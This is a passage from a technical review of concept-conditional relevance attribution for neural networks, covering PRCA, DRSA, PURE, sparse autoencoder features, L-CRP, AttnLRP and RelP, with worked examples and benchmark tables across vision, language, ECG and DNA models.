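If the choice of directions matters this much, it needs a criterion. The usual one is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most (or, if the data are not centred first, are largest on average). A network can have large activations that its output ignores, however. Chormai and colleagues therefore propose principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), which looks for the *d* perpendicular directions with the highest relevance on average. If these directions are the columns of a matrix *U*, the objective is

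$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I$$

The average covers many images of one class. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top]$, which standard software can calculate without iterative training. Replacing $c$ with $a$ turns PRCA into uncentred PCA.

For example, suppose a class has two images, with activations (4, 1) and (0, 1), and the context vector is (0, 3) for both. The output depends only on the second channel, which has an average relevance of 3. The leading direction of uncentred PCA is about (0.97, 0.26), which is almost entirely the first channel, and its average relevance is only 1.7. PRCA returns about (0.53, 0.85), with an average relevance of 4.9. This direction is closer to the second channel but still gives considerable weight to the first, which has no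 effect on the output. Relevance is a direction's activation multiplied by the output's response to that direction, so giving weight to a strongly active channel can raise the product even if that channel is irrelevant.

To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues used 50 ImageNet classes and seven classes of scenes from another dataset, Places365. For each class they took 500 training images and picked 20 random positions in each, which gave 10,000 activation vectors. They then restricted the explanation to a single direction and calculated its map. Next, they removed patches of the image in order of relevance, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and recorded how quickly the class score fell. A lower score means that the map identified the important patches sooner:

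| Explanation restricted to | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary LRP map) | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

A single PRCA direction did better than the ordinary map on VGG-16 and about as well on NFNet-F0, a more recent convolutional network. The most relevant channel, the kind of unit CRP uses, did clearly worse on both networks. On ResNet18, the differences between the last three rows are smaller than the reported error of up to 0.42.

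Part of an explanation can outperform the whole. Chormai and colleagues suggest that this is because the full set of activations contains inhibitory signals, which hide mildly relevant parts of the image in the ordinary map. PRCA leaves most of these signals out. In the example above, the direction that received 8.47 similarly excluded the −0.47 that went to its neighbour. The resulting map shows the evidence for a class more clearly, but a user who wants to know what counted against the class should also look at what PRCA left out.

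PRCA may also help against manipulated explanations. An attacker can change an image imperceptibly so that the prediction stays the same but the attribution map looks like that of an unrelated image. For photographs of Tibetan terriers altered this way, the map of the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original map than to the attacker's target. The test covered only one class in one network, so it does not establish PRCA as a defence.

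### Splitting a prediction into several strategies

PRCA finds the most relevant part of a layer but doesn't separate one concept from another. Chormai and colleagues introduce disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) to separate them. It divides a layer into *K* subspaces, each made up of several directions, and treats each subspace as one concept. The relevance of a subspace is the sum of the relevances of its directions, and DRSA ignores negative totals while it searches for the best division.

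The objective uses two generalized means, which have the form

$$M^p(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_i t_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 2, large values dominate. DRSA applies this mean over images, which favours subspaces that are highly relevant in a few images over those that are slightly relevant in all of them. Relevances of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give a mean of 2, while four relevances of 1 give only 1, although both sets add up to 4. With *p* = 0.5, small values have more influence. DRSA applies this mean over subspaces to keep relevance from concentrating in one subspace. Two subspaces with scores of 4 and 0 have a mean of 1, while two with scores of 2 have a mean of 2.

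The objective has no direct solution, so the search starts from random perpendicular directions. Each step adjusts them to increase the objective, then makes them perpendicular again. The user chooses the number of subspaces. Different starting directions may give different results.

For "basketball" in VGG-16, four subspaces roughly correspond to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. To test such divisions more widely, Chormai and colleagues repeated the patch-removal experiment with four maps at once. At each step they removed the next most relevant patches from all four maps, so maps that marked different important objects would lower the class score fastest. They included a version of DRSA that uses activations in place of the context vector:

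| Division into four subspaces | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single map) | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| By activation | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| By relevance (DRSA) | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

On VGG-16, random subspaces account for 60% of the improvement over a single map, so a large part of the gain doesn't depend on finding meaningful concepts. DRSA was still clearly better than random subspaces on both VGG-16 and NFNet-F0. It also did better than the subspaces that an earlier method, NetDissect, derived from labelled concepts. Those subspaces scored 3.36 on VGG-16. The advantage of relevance over activation was smaller, and there was none on NFNet-F0.

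The test also rewards separation into maps that mark different places. This works for a ball and a basketball court, but the colour and shape of the red stripe on the Northern Flicker's head are different concepts at the same pixels, so a division that separated them perfectly would get little credit.

In a study of six kinds of butterfly, the subspaces helped describe what classes have in common. Chormai and colleagues divided an early layer of NFNet-F0 into eight subspaces. They linked a subspace to a class if the upper quarter of that class's images had more relevance there than 85% of all the butterfly images. They linked one subspace, for a texture of white dots, to both the monarch and the admiral. The monarch also had a subspace for its orange and black wing texture, and the admiral had one for its orange pattern. The method resembles an inverse search with CRP, but it can pick up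 concepts that occur in only some images of a class because it uses upper quantiles instead of averages.

DRSA also isolated the Chinese watermark on photographs labelled "carton", which PCX had found as well. The relevance of one subspace separated images with the watermark from those without it with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for clustering ordinary LRP maps into the same number of groups. Chormai and colleagues then pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the images from four other classes, such as "crate" and "envelope", and accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 points without retraining. Retraining the last layer on images with watermarks recovered 4.8 points, but someone had to make those images first.

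### One channel with several meanings

A single channel can respond to both hairy dogs and mazes. Rotating the layer's axes doesn't help a user who wants to keep the original channels. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that different groups of lower channels, or circuits, activate such a channel on different occasions. If so, the lower channels should reveal which meaning is active in a given image.

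Suppose a channel computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ detects shaggy hair and $x_2$ detects the walls of a maze. A photograph of a dog gives (4, 0) and one of a maze gives (0, 4). The channel's activation is 4 both times, but all the relevance flows to $x_1$ for the dog and to $x_2$ for the maze. PURE uses this difference as follows:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the channel most.
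2. For each image, start a backward pass at the channel and record the relevance of every channel in the layer below.
3. Group the resulting vectors with *k*-means, a clustering method that assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres.
4. Treat each group as a separate "virtual" channel with its own reference examples.
5. For a new image, calculate the same vector and assign it to the nearest centre.

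The backward pass covers only one layer. By default, it multiplies activations by gradients, which is a simple form of LRP in a ReLU network. This is the calculation CRP uses for a composition graph, repeated over many images.

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. In ResNet50, it split one channel into printed letters and orcas, and another into lipstick and boars. For a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 channels, splitting the channel in two made its examples much more uniform. Many others already had a single meaning, and splitting them produced only two similar groups.

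An earlier method also splits channels by clustering, but it compares the activations of the whole layer that contains the channel, and these reflect everything in the image. For one channel that detects vegetation on the horizon, the images also contained airplanes or boats, so their layer activations differed more than the vegetation alone would explain. Relevance propagated from the channel leaves out most of this unrelated content.

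To compare the two methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the reference examples to the parts that mattered and converted them into vectors with CLIP. The vectors should be similar within a group and dissimilar between groups. PURE did better than clustering by activation for all three networks and for two to five groups. It did almost as well as clustering the cropped images directly with DINOv2, another large vision model.

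CLIP isn't always a reliable standard. One channel appeared to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP put the windmills and dogs in different groups. PURE also makes errors. When many of a channel's top images came from one class, such as "lacewing" (an insect), they were so similar that they formed a group regardless of meaning. Some channels had three meanings and didn't split well into two groups. Nobody has to label the images, but someone has to choose the number of groups. The evaluation involved no human viewers.

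PURE changes only the explanation. Later layers still receive a single activation from the channel, 4 for both the dog and the maze, and can distinguish the two only by using other channels. The virtual channels can give CRP a better label for a particular image, but they don't show that the rest of the network processes the meanings separately.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Perpendicular directions have another limitation, which is that a layer can't have more of them than it has channels. If a network represents thousands of concepts in a layer with a few hundred channels, some of the directions must overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that looks for such overlapping directions. Researchers train it on the activations of one layer, to describe each activation vector with a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. It then rebuilds the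 original vector from those features:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature *i*, $v_i$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant bias, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the features do not reproduce. Training reduces this error while either penalizing the total activation or allowing only a fixed number of active features.

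In concept-conditional attribution, the feature replaces the channel. Its activation is $a_i$ and the output's sensitivity to it is $v_i \cdot c$, so its relevance is $a_i (v_i \cdot c)$. A user who ran the network on the reconstruction alone would be explaining a slightly different network. To avoid this, the reconstruction error can be kept as an additional term with relevance $\varepsilon \cdot c$.

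The layer from before has activations (3, 1), context vector (2, 2) and a total relevance of 8. An SAE with no bias might describe these activations with two features, which have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and activations 2 and 1. The reconstruction is then (2.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.4, 0.2). The features have relevances of 4 and 2.8, and the error has 1.2. These add up to 8, but 15% of the relevance belongs to the error, which has no reference examples and no name. A list of relevant features that omits the error can look more complete than it is.

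### What drives a CLIP prediction?

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, use SAE features to explain CLIP itself, which scores how well an image matches a text by the cosine similarity of their vectors. They trained an SAE on the image representation after CLIP's last block, with 30,000 features, at most 64 of which are active per image. They include the SAE's bias and reconstruction error as two extra terms whose activation is always 1, so they explain exactly the representation CLIP uses.

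Their relevance score is activation times gradient, not LRP. It estimates how far the similarity *y* between an image and a text would fall if a feature's activation were zero. After some algebra, and leaving aside a small bias in CLIP's final normalization step, it becomes

$$R_j = a_j s_j \left(\cos(v_j, t) - y \cos(v_j, x)\right)$$

where *t* is the text vector, *x* is the image vector, $v_j$ is the feature's direction after the final processing steps, and $s_j$ is a positive scale factor. The first cosine measures how well the feature matches the text. Researchers often use it alone, under the name Logit Lens. The second term corrects for the rest of the image. Suppose *y* is 0.3 and a feature has a cosine of 0.2 with the text and 0.8 with the image. The bracket is 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, so removing the feature would slightly raise the similarity, even though the feature matches the text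 to some extent.

Unlike LRP relevance, these scores are not shares of the output. Cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, so multiplying every activation by the same factor wouldn't change it. Given the formula, this means that the scores of all the features, the bias and the error add up to zero. A feature with a high score supports the match, but its score can't be converted into a percentage of the similarity.

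Dreyer and colleagues tested the scores by removing each image's ten most relevant features one at a time, and by starting with no features and adding the most relevant ones back. Activation times gradient did well in both tests, and its advantage was clearest when features were added back. For removal, multiplying the activation by the Logit Lens score worked about as well, as did integrated gradients, which takes several times as long. In two of the larger CLIP models, some of the most active features contributed nothing to the match or counted against it, which is consistent with the case for RelMax over ActMax.

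The SAE yielded a much greater variety of concepts than PCA, with 5,363 distinct labels compared with fewer than 500. But not all of its features were clear. Of the 17,455 features with enough activity to analyze, most had reference examples that looked less alike than expected. Features with stronger top activations had more uniform examples, with a correlation of 0.75. A user who replaces channels with SAE features therefore still has to check whether each feature has a recognizable meaning.

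To find mistakes, Dreyer and colleagues recorded how relevant each feature usually is for photographs of a class. They then looked at photographs of other things that CLIP matched strongly with the class name, and flagged features whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above normal. After inspecting the flagged features by hand, they counted 232 problems:

| Cause of the false match | Cases |
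|---|---|
| Compound names, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Misleading associations in the data | 57 |
| Text visible in the image | 21 |

Two thirds of the cases came from the class names rather than the images. An explanation that only marked pixels could show that a construction crane had matched the word "crane", but not that the same word also matched a feature for birds. The counts come from a search for unusual cases, so they don't measure how often CLIP makes such mistakes.

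Dreyer and colleagues also looked at melanoma again, using a version of CLIP trained on skin images with a simple classifier on top. Two of the most relevant features responded to red or pink backgrounds, which the classifier used as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the images, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other conditions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then retrained the classifier after adding random amounts of the "red" direction to the image vectors, so that redness no longer predicted the label. After retraining, adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

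This result doesn't depend on the relevance scores, because the test changes the pictures and measures accuracy. It suggests that a direction can capture redness well enough to correct for it, whereas removing labelled channels didn't work in the earlier audit. But the two studies used different networks, and retraining also worked in the earlier one, so the improvement may be due as much to retraining as to the direction.

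### From features to pixels and circuits

A feature's relevance to the output doesn't show what in the image activated the feature. In a convolutional network, an activation's position roughly indicates which part of the image caused it. Position is a less reliable guide in a vision transformer, the type of network used in this CLIP study, because the network divides an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information among all of them. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) therefore start a backward pass at the feature's activation and continue through the SAE and the transformer to the image, using a version of LRP adapted to transformers. This is the counterpart of a CRP map that starts from a channel's activations. The reconstruction error doesn't affect the result, because the pass goes through the part of the SAE that calculates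 the features, not the part that rebuilds the vector.

One feature, which Han and colleagues call "despair", was most active on a patch of empty floor, but the backward pass traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The researchers report that the feature is active only when the pills appear together with a frowning face, which no one could guess from the most active patch alone.

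To see how common such cases are, they inspected 100 features in each layer by hand. Features whose activation was far from its source were rare in the early layers and made up about 14% in layer 22. For the other 86%, the most active patches were a reasonable guide to the source. They also started with a blank image and restored patches in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked the patches by relevance than when they ranked them by activation. This is good evidence that the maps show what activates a feature, but not that the feature affects any prediction.

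Other work connects features to each other, in order to find the circuit behind a particular behaviour. The most direct method is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from a different input and measures how the output changes. It requires a new run for every component. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, estimate the result for all components from a single backward pass:

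$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \rho$$

The vector ρ holds the relevance per unit of activation, so it plays the same role as the context vector in PRCA. An older approximation uses the gradient instead. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patching for the outputs of the fully connected blocks in GPT-2 Large, a language model. On 100 pairs of prompts about who receives an object, the correlation with patching was 0.956 for LRP and 0.006 for gradients. They tested SAE features separately, in a much smaller model, by looking for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. There LRP was about as faithful as integrated gradients and took less computation.

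A faithful circuit may not be the only one, since researchers have found that different sets of attention heads and other components can explain the same behaviour equally well. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is still unknown whether circuits of SAE features have the same problem.

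## Does the method carry over to other models and data?

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks that assign a single label to a whole photograph. These networks have everything CRP needs. Their layers have established LRP rules, the class score is an obvious starting point for the backward pass, the channels are units to condition on, and people can usually see what a set of photographs has in common. Other models or kinds of data may lack one or more of these.

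In theory, LRP works for any network whose calculations form a graph without loops. Achtibat and colleagues point out in the founding paper that this includes all the common architectures. But a new kind of layer often needs its own rule, and researchers have had to adapt LRP separately for recurrent networks and graph networks. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this repeated work by running LRP over the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch already records to calculate gradients.

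### Starting from a mask or a box

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, and an object detector draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Ordinary attribution maps often add little for these tasks, because the map for a bus tends to look like the bus-shaped mask the network has already produced. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues therefore extended CRP to both tasks, under the name L-CRP, in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2023).

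The main change is the starting relevance. A segmentation network has a score $f_{(p,q,c)}(x)$ for every class *c* at every position (*p*, *q*). To explain class *y*, L-CRP starts from

$$R_{(p,q,c)}^L(x \mid \theta) = \delta_{cy}\, f_{(p,q,c)}(x)\, \mathbf{1}_{(p,q)}(x \mid y)$$

The last factor is 1 where *y* has the highest class score and 0 elsewhere. Suppose three pixels have "horse" scores of 4, 3 and 1, but "grass" scores higher at the third. The backward pass starts from (4, 3, 0) and distributes a total relevance of 7. The resulting map is the sum of the separate explanations for each pixel in the mask. A user can also keep only part of the mask, such as the wheels of the bus, to see what the network used there. Because the starting values add up over the mask, a large object usually starts with much more relevance than a small one. Shares of relevance are therefore easier to compare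 than totals.

An object detector gives each box a score for every class and four numbers for the box's position and size. For box *k* and class *y*, L-CRP starts from the class score alone:

$$R_{(b,c)}^L(x \mid \theta) = \delta_{bk}\, \delta_{cy}\, f_{(b,c)}(x)$$

In an object detector, CRP explains the class score of one predicted box at a time, so two dogs in one photograph get separate explanations. Each explanation covers why the network classified the contents of the box as a dog, but not why it predicted the box's edges where it did. In the layers below the output, the CRP mask works as it does in a classifier.

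Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP on UNet with street scenes from CityScapes, DeepLabV3+ with Pascal VOC 2012, and the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 with MS COCO 2017. They set channels to zero in order of importance and measured how far the output fell. On all four networks, ranking channels by relevance identified influential ones sooner than ranking by activation. On UNet, relevance computed with LRP's epsilon rule scored 4.54 and activation scored 2.83, where higher is better. But LRP didn't always score highest. On DeepLabV3+, the epsilon rule scored 3.25, while GradCAM, a method based on plain gradients, scored 3.79.

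The explanations were also long. To cover 80% of the relevance with the gamma rule, a person would have to study between 18% and 41% of a layer's channels, depending on the network. In a layer with 512 channels, even 18% means studying about 93 sets of reference examples.

### Measuring reliance on the background

In these datasets, people have already marked where each object is. Dreyer and colleagues use those masks and boxes to measure how much of a concept's evidence comes from outside the object. Their context score for concept *i* is

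$$C_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p,q} a_{(p,q,i)}^{+}(x_j)\, \bar{m}_{(p,q)}(x_j)}{\sum_{p,q} a_{(p,q,i)}^{+}(x_j)}$$

Here $a^{+}$ is the positive part of the concept-conditional map, $\bar{m}$ is 1 on the background and 0 on the object, and the average is taken over *n* examples of a class. If a map has a relevance of 6 on the object and 2 on the background, the score for that example is 0.25.

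Activations are a poor substitute for relevance in this formula. One YOLOv6 channel responds to giraffes' spotted skin. In a photograph with several giraffes, it activates on all of them, so most of its activation lies outside the box around any one animal. But the L-CRP map for a single box is mostly confined to the giraffe in that box. The score also has to be calculated separately for each class, because one channel can serve several purposes. A channel for the texture of waves responded to bed blankets, birds' feathers and the water around boats.

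To check the scores, the researchers covered the backgrounds with noise, grey or random colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. A concept with a high context score should change a lot.

| Map used for the context score | Correlation with measured change | Typical error, range over four networks |
|---|---|---|
| L-CRP map at the pixels | 69.4% | 15.7 to 19.8 points |
| LRP relevance inside the layer | 66.8% | 16.9 to 21.9 points |
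| Activation inside the layer | 65.1% | 35.5 to 47.6 points |
| GradCAM | 24.7% | 23.1 to 27.8 points |

L-CRP did best, but only slightly better than the relevance that ordinary LRP already calculates inside the layer. Activation ranked the concepts almost as well and mainly overestimated how much they depended on background. The test compares relevance with changes in relevance, so it doesn't establish that the background affected the detections.

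YOLOv6 detected frisbees partly through channels for dogs, and Dreyer and colleagues tested this with direct interventions. When they painted a dog out of a photograph, the network no longer found the frisbee. When they left the dog in but set the dog channels to zero, the frisbee score fell by about 6%. Zeroing the same channels had no significant effect when there was no dog in the picture. Zeroing the channels had a much smaller effect than removing the dog, which suggests that they carried only part of the information about it, although painting over an animal can also change a picture in other ways.

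The network showed a similar dependence between surfboards and people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. Removing "person" channels lowered the score for surfboards more than removing "surfboard" channels lowered the score for people. In some photographs, setting three background channels to zero made the network miss the surfboard.

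### Why attention breaks the simple rule

L-CRP needed no new propagation rules for its convolutional networks, but transformers do need them. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words in a language model and patches in an image model. Each token has a vector of activations. In an attention layer, every token collects information from the others:

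$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji} V_{ip}$$

The layer calculates a query, a key and a value vector for each token, which are the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*. The better the query of token *j* matches the key of token *i*, the larger the attention weight $A_{ji}$. Softmax makes each token's weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The output for token *j* is a weighted average of the values. The constant $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key.

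Plain LRP assumes that a unit multiplies its inputs by weights fixed by training, so the inputs can receive all the relevance. This assumption fails in attention, where both factors of the product $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ depend on the input. Softmax causes a second problem, because each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs. Even when every input is zero, each of its *N* outputs is 1/*N*, and that amount can't reasonably be attributed to any input.

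Layer normalization, which transformers use throughout, subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. If all the activations double, the output stays almost exactly the same. A linear approximation at the actual input therefore assigns almost no relevance to the activations. The constant term absorbs a fraction Var/(Var + ε) of the relevance, where ε here is a small number that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁶, that fraction is 99.9999%.

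An earlier method, CP-LRP, avoids these problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor in the normalization as constants. Relevance then flows only through the values, so none of it reaches the queries and keys that determine the attention weights. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between the attention layers.

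### The AttnLRP rules

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive a separate rule for each of the three operations. For softmax, with inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and relevance $R_i^l$ arriving from above, the rule is

$$R_i^{l-1} = x_i \Big(R_i^l - s_i \sum_j R_j^l\Big)$$

Suppose the softmax inputs are 1.1 and 0, which give outputs of about 0.75 and 0.25, and the outputs receive relevance of 3 and 0. The first input gets 1.1 × (3 − 0.75 × 3), or about 0.8, and the second gets 0. A hidden bias absorbs the remaining 2.2. The rule deliberately does not conserve relevance across the inputs, because softmax produces part of its output regardless of the input. Achtibat and colleagues report that most variants that enforce conservation for softmax can produce extreme values.

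For the product of attention weights and values, the method first divides relevance among the terms of the sum, as ordinary LRP does, and then splits each term's share equally between its two factors. The equal split is reasonable because setting either factor to zero removes the whole product. Suppose a token attends to two others with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. If the output has a relevance of 10, the two terms get 6 and 4. The weight 0.75 and the value 4 then get 3 each, and the weight 0.25 and the value 8 get 2 each. These shares add up to 10, so this step does conserve relevance.

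For layer normalization, relevance passes through the division unchanged. CP-LRP had already used this rule as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues show that it follows from a Taylor expansion around zero instead of around the actual input.

They compared AttnLRP with other methods on models from 2023 and earlier. For three of the tests, they replaced parts of the input, starting with either the most or the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For the other two, they took questions that the model had answered correctly and checked how often the most relevant token lay in the passage containing the answer. Higher numbers are better throughout:

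| Method | ViT-B-16, images | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, next word | Mixtral 8x7b, answers | Flan-T5-XL, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Attention weights and gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

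AttnLRP had the best result in every column, with a tie in the last, but on the image model, 96% of its improvement over the original CP-LRP came from replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear layers. The new attention rules added the rest. These rules seem to matter more in Mixtral, which also uses softmax to choose which of its "expert" blocks process a token. The tests on answers assume that the model relied only on the marked passage, an assumption the researchers admit is not entirely accurate.

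LRP scores can still differ from the effect measured by removing an input. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this difference.

### Neurons in a language model

With these rules, one backward pass gives the relevance of every unit in a transformer, including units in the feed-forward blocks. Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated this on Phi-1.5, a small language model. They gave it the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", and the model continued it with "Arctic". One of the most relevant units was unit 3948 in layer 17. To find out what it represented, they collected the sentences from Wikipedia summaries that activated it most, then ran a backward pass from the unit to highlight the words responsible. The sentences were about freezing temperatures and cold winters.

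This is the CRP procedure applied to sentences instead of photographs, although the examples come from ActMax, not RelMax. In a language model, each of these units also adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state when active. Comparing that vector with the vocabulary gives further evidence of the unit's meaning by showing which next words the unit makes more likely. For unit 3948, these included "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing".

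The researchers then switched off unit 3948 and strongly amplified a unit associated with sweets, and the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying a unit associated with dryness changed the answer to "desert". These changes support the labels for the amplified units, but they are weaker evidence for the original relevance scores, since amplifying a candy unit might well make the model write about candy whatever it had relied on before. The documentation of LXT, the AttnLRP software library, recommends the same combination of relevance and ActMax for labelling the features of sparse autoencoders.

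### Comparing relevance with activation patching

A more systematic check compares relevance with activation patching. RelP uses LRP to estimate patching results, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on GPT-2 Large, discussed in the previous section, and seven other language models. The prompts come in pairs, and a typical one has the form "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The other prompt in the pair swaps Tom's and Anna's roles.

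The table gives the correlation with real patching for four of the models, first for the gradient-based estimate and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running total to which every attention layer and feed-forward block adds its output.

| Model | Feed-forward outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
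| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models, the exception being the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for a pair of prompts, about the same compute as the gradient-based estimate.

The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are much less convincing. Its correlations, between 0.549 and 0.622, account for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the effects of patching. The much smaller Qwen2-0.5B had correlations between 0.922 and 0.981. The correlation for the residual stream was also lower in the larger GPT-2 and Pythia models. With so few models, this may be a coincidence, but it's a reason not to assume that the nearly perfect results for small models apply to large ones.

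RelP used no special rule for attention in these experiments. It treated the divisor in layer normalization as a constant and passed relevance unchanged through the activation functions, with an extra rule for the multiplicative gates in Qwen2 and Gemma. Much of its advantage over gradients must therefore come from layers outside attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that more careful rules for attention might improve RelP further.

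Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. But removing the reconstruction errors of the autoencoders in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the features did not describe it completely. They also cite 2025 work by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, who used LRP to decide which parts of a language model to remove, both to compress it and to find circuits.

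Circuit discovery with RelP requires pairs of matching prompts and an answer that can be scored at a single token. Those conditions don't hold for a long, free-form answer. RelP also gives each component one number and doesn't show which words its relevance came from. Finding those words still requires a concept-conditional map.

### Heartbeats

For signals, a position in a channel is a moment in time. For an example in the founding paper, Achtibat and colleagues trained a small network with three one-dimensional convolutional layers on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 47 people. The network assigns each 1.2-second input to one of five types of heartbeat. Its average accuracy was 89%, compared with 93.4% for a deeper network in earlier work.

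One example was a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that begins in the heart's lower chambers, which the network had classified correctly. The beat appears on the recording as a tall peak followed by a valley, and most of the relevance was on the steep drop and the slight rebound after it. CRP divided this relevance among channels for high signals, low signals and combinations of the two. The reference examples were short pieces of other recordings, cropped to the receptive field. On average, channel 41 in the last convolutional layer was the most relevant for this type of beat.

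The example shows that the calculation works on a signal, but it gives little evidence of how reliable such explanations are. Channel 41 had 4.4% of the total absolute relevance, which is well above the average of 1.6% for a layer with 64 channels but still a small part of the decision. The researchers write in their text that the channel detects a peak followed by a valley, but a figure caption calls it "low, rising signal". Since even they describe it in two ways, a label for a wave shape needs more careful checking than one for an obvious object such as a bow tie.

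How the data are displayed also matters. Achtibat and colleagues kept the usual plot of voltage over time because physicians know it, and they note that voice recordings are easier to read as frequency plots.

LRP also works on transformers that forecast time series. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version based on AttnLRP and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many cases. This produces a general ranking of inputs but does not involve internal concepts.

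### DNA sequences

A row of DNA sequences is much harder to read than a row of photographs or even heartbeats, so *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* compares what a network detects with a database of known patterns. The network takes a stretch of 512 DNA bases from a zebrafish embryo and predicts how accessible that stretch is in each of 12 cell types. Accessibility depends partly on motifs, short patterns that gene-regulating proteins recognize. If the network has learned sensible biology, some of its filters should respond to motifs.

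The network has 352 filters in five convolutional layers, too many to examine one by one for every cell type. The researchers first group filters whose relevance tends to vary together. They then test whether a group's relevance adds information about measured differences between cell types beyond what the other filters' relevance provides. The procedure starts with a whole layer and moves to smaller groups only where the test finds such information. It selected 112 filters, with at most a 2.5% probability of any false selection across the network if the tests' assumptions hold.

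The researchers didn't just choose the filters with the most relevance, and a simulation shows why. They built a network in which some filters affected the output but had no connection with the true values. Ranking by relevance chose at least one of these uninformative filters in almost every run. The maps didn't help identify them, because the maps were equally clean for informative and uninformative filters. A clear concept-conditional map can show what a filter detects, but not whether the filter helps predict real measurements.

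The researchers matched each selected filter to motifs as follows:

1. Take sequences in which the relevant cell type has the highest measured accessibility, and keep the 500 for which the filter has the most relevance.
2. For each sequence, calculate the concept-conditional map for that filter and cell type.
3. Use TF-MoDISco, a program for finding recurring patterns in attribution maps, to combine the maps into a few patterns.
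4. Compare each pattern with 1,019 known motifs from the JASPAR database and report the closest match.

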